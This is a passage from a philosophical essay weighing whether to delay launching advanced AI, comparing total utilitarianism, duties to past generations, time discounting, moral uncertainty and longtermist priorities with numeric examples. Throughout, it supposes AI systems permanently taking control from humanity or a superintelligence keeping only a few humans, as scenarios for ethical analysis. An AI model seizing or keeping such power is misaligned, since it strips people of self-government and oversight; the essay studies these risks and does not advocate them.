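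For a total utilitarian, the right choice in the comfortable version depends on how good lives are forecast to be under AI rule. If the same number of people would live but their lives would be 1% worse, the expected loss is equivalent to 10 billion lives, and waiting is clearly right. Going ahead is right if their lives would be 1% better, and even a duty to past generations worth 200 million lives would not change that decision.

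However, a duty need not work like this kind of calculation. A trustee can take some risks with the estate without breaking her trust. She does nothing wrong by accepting a 1 in 500 chance of losing it if that is the only way to save the beneficiaries' lives, but she does wrong if she takes the same risk to get ahead of a rival trustee. On this view, the duty to the dead gives little reason to oppose a well-tested system that would save 40 million people, but considerable reason to oppose a company that skips the tests to launch before its competitors.

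### How many of the dead have a claim?

Roughly a hundred billion people have lived and died. If each has a separate claim on us, even slight claims might add up to a strong duty. But for the total to equal 20 billion lives, each claim would have to weigh a fifth as much as a living person's life. It is hard to believe that someone who left us nothing in particular, and had no view about who should govern the twenty-first century, has a claim that strong.

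If only people who made sacrifices for self-government have a claim, there are far fewer claims to add up. Even with a hundred million such people, each would need a claim worth two hundred lives. The doctors and miners among the dead may also have claims on the other side.

A contractualist who refuses to add up different people's complaints avoids this arithmetic by comparing only the strongest individual complaint on each side, but this does little to strengthen the duty. A woman of fifty who will die of cancer during the year's delay stands to lose the rest of her life. Edith's complaint is that a loss of control might undo what she gave ten years of her life to achieve. The woman with cancer surely has the stronger complaint.

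The limit on sacrifice is harder to apply. After a year's delay, 40 million people would each have lost the chance of another 1,400 years, far more than Edith or Michael gave up. But before the delay, each person has on average a 0.5% chance of being among them. That is an expected loss of seven years, less than the ten that Michael gave Jeff. A second year of delay would raise the average expected loss above ten years.

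The expected loss from waiting also varies widely around the average. A healthy twenty-year-old has less than one chance in a thousand of dying during the year, so would lose about one expected year of life by waiting. Someone of eighty-five might have one chance in ten, and would lose 140 expected years. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have most to gain from an early launch. If the limit applies to each person separately, the dead could ask the young and healthy to wait but not the old and ill. But the launch date is the same for everyone, so a government that chose to wait should at least spend heavily on medical treatment for the people least able to wait.

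### Caring less about distant lives

The total utilitarian's answer assumes that a life in a million years counts as much as a life today. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend caring less about well-being the further in the future it is. They base this on who is able to help whom, not on later people being worth less.

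Suppose a mining disaster has trapped people in two shafts, and a one-way tunnel lets rescuers pass from shaft A to shaft B. Only rescuers in A can help the people trapped there, while rescuers from both shafts can help the people in B. If everyone gave equal weight to both groups, those in B would receive more care. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should give priority to their own shaft. Similarly, people alive now can get help only from each other, while later people will also have their own contemporaries to help them.

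Another worry is how much the present could be asked to give up. The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation could make and that would pay a small return forever. If all generations counted equally, almost any sacrifice by the first would be justified, because infinitely many later people would gain.

The mineshaft argument gives less support to neglecting a permanent loss of control. We may leave some problems for later because later people will be able to solve them, but they won't be able to take back power that we hand over irreversibly. By Beard and Kaczmarek's own reasoning, people who are uniquely placed to help have a stronger duty to do so. The two also accept that generations can have special ties through projects too large for one generation to complete, a view close to Burke's idea of a partnership between generations.

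Beard and Kaczmarek argue that a time preference only slightly weakens our obligation to make sure humanity has a future, but greatly weakens our obligation to make the distant future marginally better. Without a time preference, losing 0.01% of well-being in 100,000 years might matter as much as losing half of today's well-being, but with one it hardly matters at all.

Whether the first effect is slight depends on the discount rate. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. At that rate, eight billion people continuing indefinitely count for as much as a thousand years of the present population, or a hundred billion lives of eighty years. A one-in-500 chance of losing this future is an expected loss of 200 million lives, so it would still be right to wait a year rather than save the 40 million. At 0.8%, close to the present death rate,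 the future counts for only 12.5 billion lives. The expected loss falls to 25 million, so it becomes right to go ahead. A duty to the dead would reverse this if it were worth more than 7.5 billion lives, down from the 12 billion needed when future people didn't count at all.

Discounting future years also makes very long lives less attractive. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's 1,400 years count as about 33 and the ordinary 40 as about 18, so the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. Impatience can still favour an early launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer. But someone can't consistently discount humanity's distant future while counting the last thousand years of their own life in full.

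### When we aren't sure which view is right

Most people who have thought about these views are unsure which to accept. One way to decide is to multiply what is at stake on each view by the probability that the view is true. Suppose again that losing control would kill everyone. Under total utilitarianism, going ahead loses a trillion lives, and if only existing people count, it saves 24 million. By this method, someone who thought total utilitarianism had even one chance in 40,000 of being true should wait. A duty to the dead worth a billion lives would add only two million to the trillion.

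With this method, the view with the largest numbers determines almost every result. The method also assumes that all the views measure value on the same scale, but there is no obvious way to express a duty as a number of lives. *D* served only to work out how much weight the duty would need.

Another method is to imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. Suppose the view that counts only existing people has 45 seats, total utilitarianism has 40, and the duty to the dead has 15. If losing control would kill everyone, the duty to the dead sides with total utilitarianism and the parliament votes 55 to 45 to wait, so the duty decides the result even though it added almost nothing to the sum.

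The duty has less influence if people would live on under AI rule and be happier, because both large parties would then vote to go ahead. But the members representing the dead could bargain, because they care a great deal about something the others might concede with little loss. They might offer to support an early launch if people kept a working way to take back control. If that delayed the launch by a few months, the other parties might well agree.

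The duty also matters more if the value of humanity's future has an upper limit, since a larger population could not then outweigh everything else. But the limit would have to be low, because even if the future could be worth at most a hundred billion lives, a one-in-500 chance of losing it would be an expected loss of 200 million lives.

### Extinction or loss of control?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists have concentrated on preventing existential catastrophes, which needn't involve extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligence that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves a few human beings, as we conserve giant pandas. A total utilitarian would regard this as almost as bad as extinction, but someone who counts only existing people would regard it as much better than extinction,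 provided the conserved people were the ones already alive.

A duty to the dead could affect how longtermists divide their money between preventing extinction and preventing disempowerment. Suppose one project would reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and another would reduce the chance of comfortable disempowerment by a full point. If we count only existing people, the first saves eight million expected lives. The second is worth the same if disempowerment is as bad for each living person as a one-in-ten chance of death. Now suppose we also have a duty to the dead worth 100 million lives, which either outcome would completely violate. The first project is then worth 8.1 million lives and the second nine million. The duty adds only one million expected lives to the second project, far too few to justify letting 40 million people die, but it could still decide which project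 to fund.

### Human survival or valuable successors?

Barnett's point about AI civilisation matters most for the total utilitarian. If AI successors were certain to have as much good in their lives as humans would have had, the only loss from extinction would be the deaths of people alive now, and the total utilitarian in the example would agree with going ahead. But if the successors' future contained even 1% less good, the expected loss would be 10 billion lives and waiting would be right again.

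Barnett thinks we have little evidence about whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than ours, and that assuming it would be worse is a prejudice in favour of our own species. Even if he is right, waiting keeps the choice open, because humans who stay in control could still create AI successors later.

A longtermist who was fairly confident that AI successors would be conscious might put more effort into making their lives good and less into keeping humans in charge. A duty to pass on self-government would be a reason to return some of that effort to human control, but a duty to make past sacrifices worthwhile might not be, since happy successors could fulfil it. If the successors would be much happier than us and future welfare counts fully, neither duty could outweigh the difference in welfare.

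### Survival or a better future?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that longtermists should give more attention to how good the future will be if we survive. He counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving humanity can expect only 10% of the value of the best achievable future. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's expected value if we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

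MacAskill isn't confident that improving the future should come first, because it may be much harder to do. He also says that special obligations to people in the present generally favour survival, but he doesn't discuss obligations to the dead. If those obligations favoured only survival, meeting them would have to be worth three and a half times as much as the best achievable future to make up the difference between 2% and 72%.

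Obligations to past generations favour a good future as well as survival. The abolitionists wanted a just world, and a future that permanently tolerated some new form of slavery would fail them even if humanity lasted for a billion years. On Kaczmarek and Beard's account, too, an excellent future would do more for past benefactors than a mediocre one.

MacAskill's immediate aim also resembles what a trustee of self-government would want. He calls it "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes even though it hasn't yet settled what they are. In a viatopia, existential risk is low, many futures remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

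Reducing the risk of extinction can conflict with that aim. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would permanently increase authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. Refusing such a government leaves 99% of the future's expected value, while accepting it leaves 95%. The same comparison applies to what Edith won. Extinction would undo all of it, but has only a 1% chance of happening. If the world government were certain to undo even a tenth, she would have a stronger complaint against those who set it up than against those who accepted the 1% risk.
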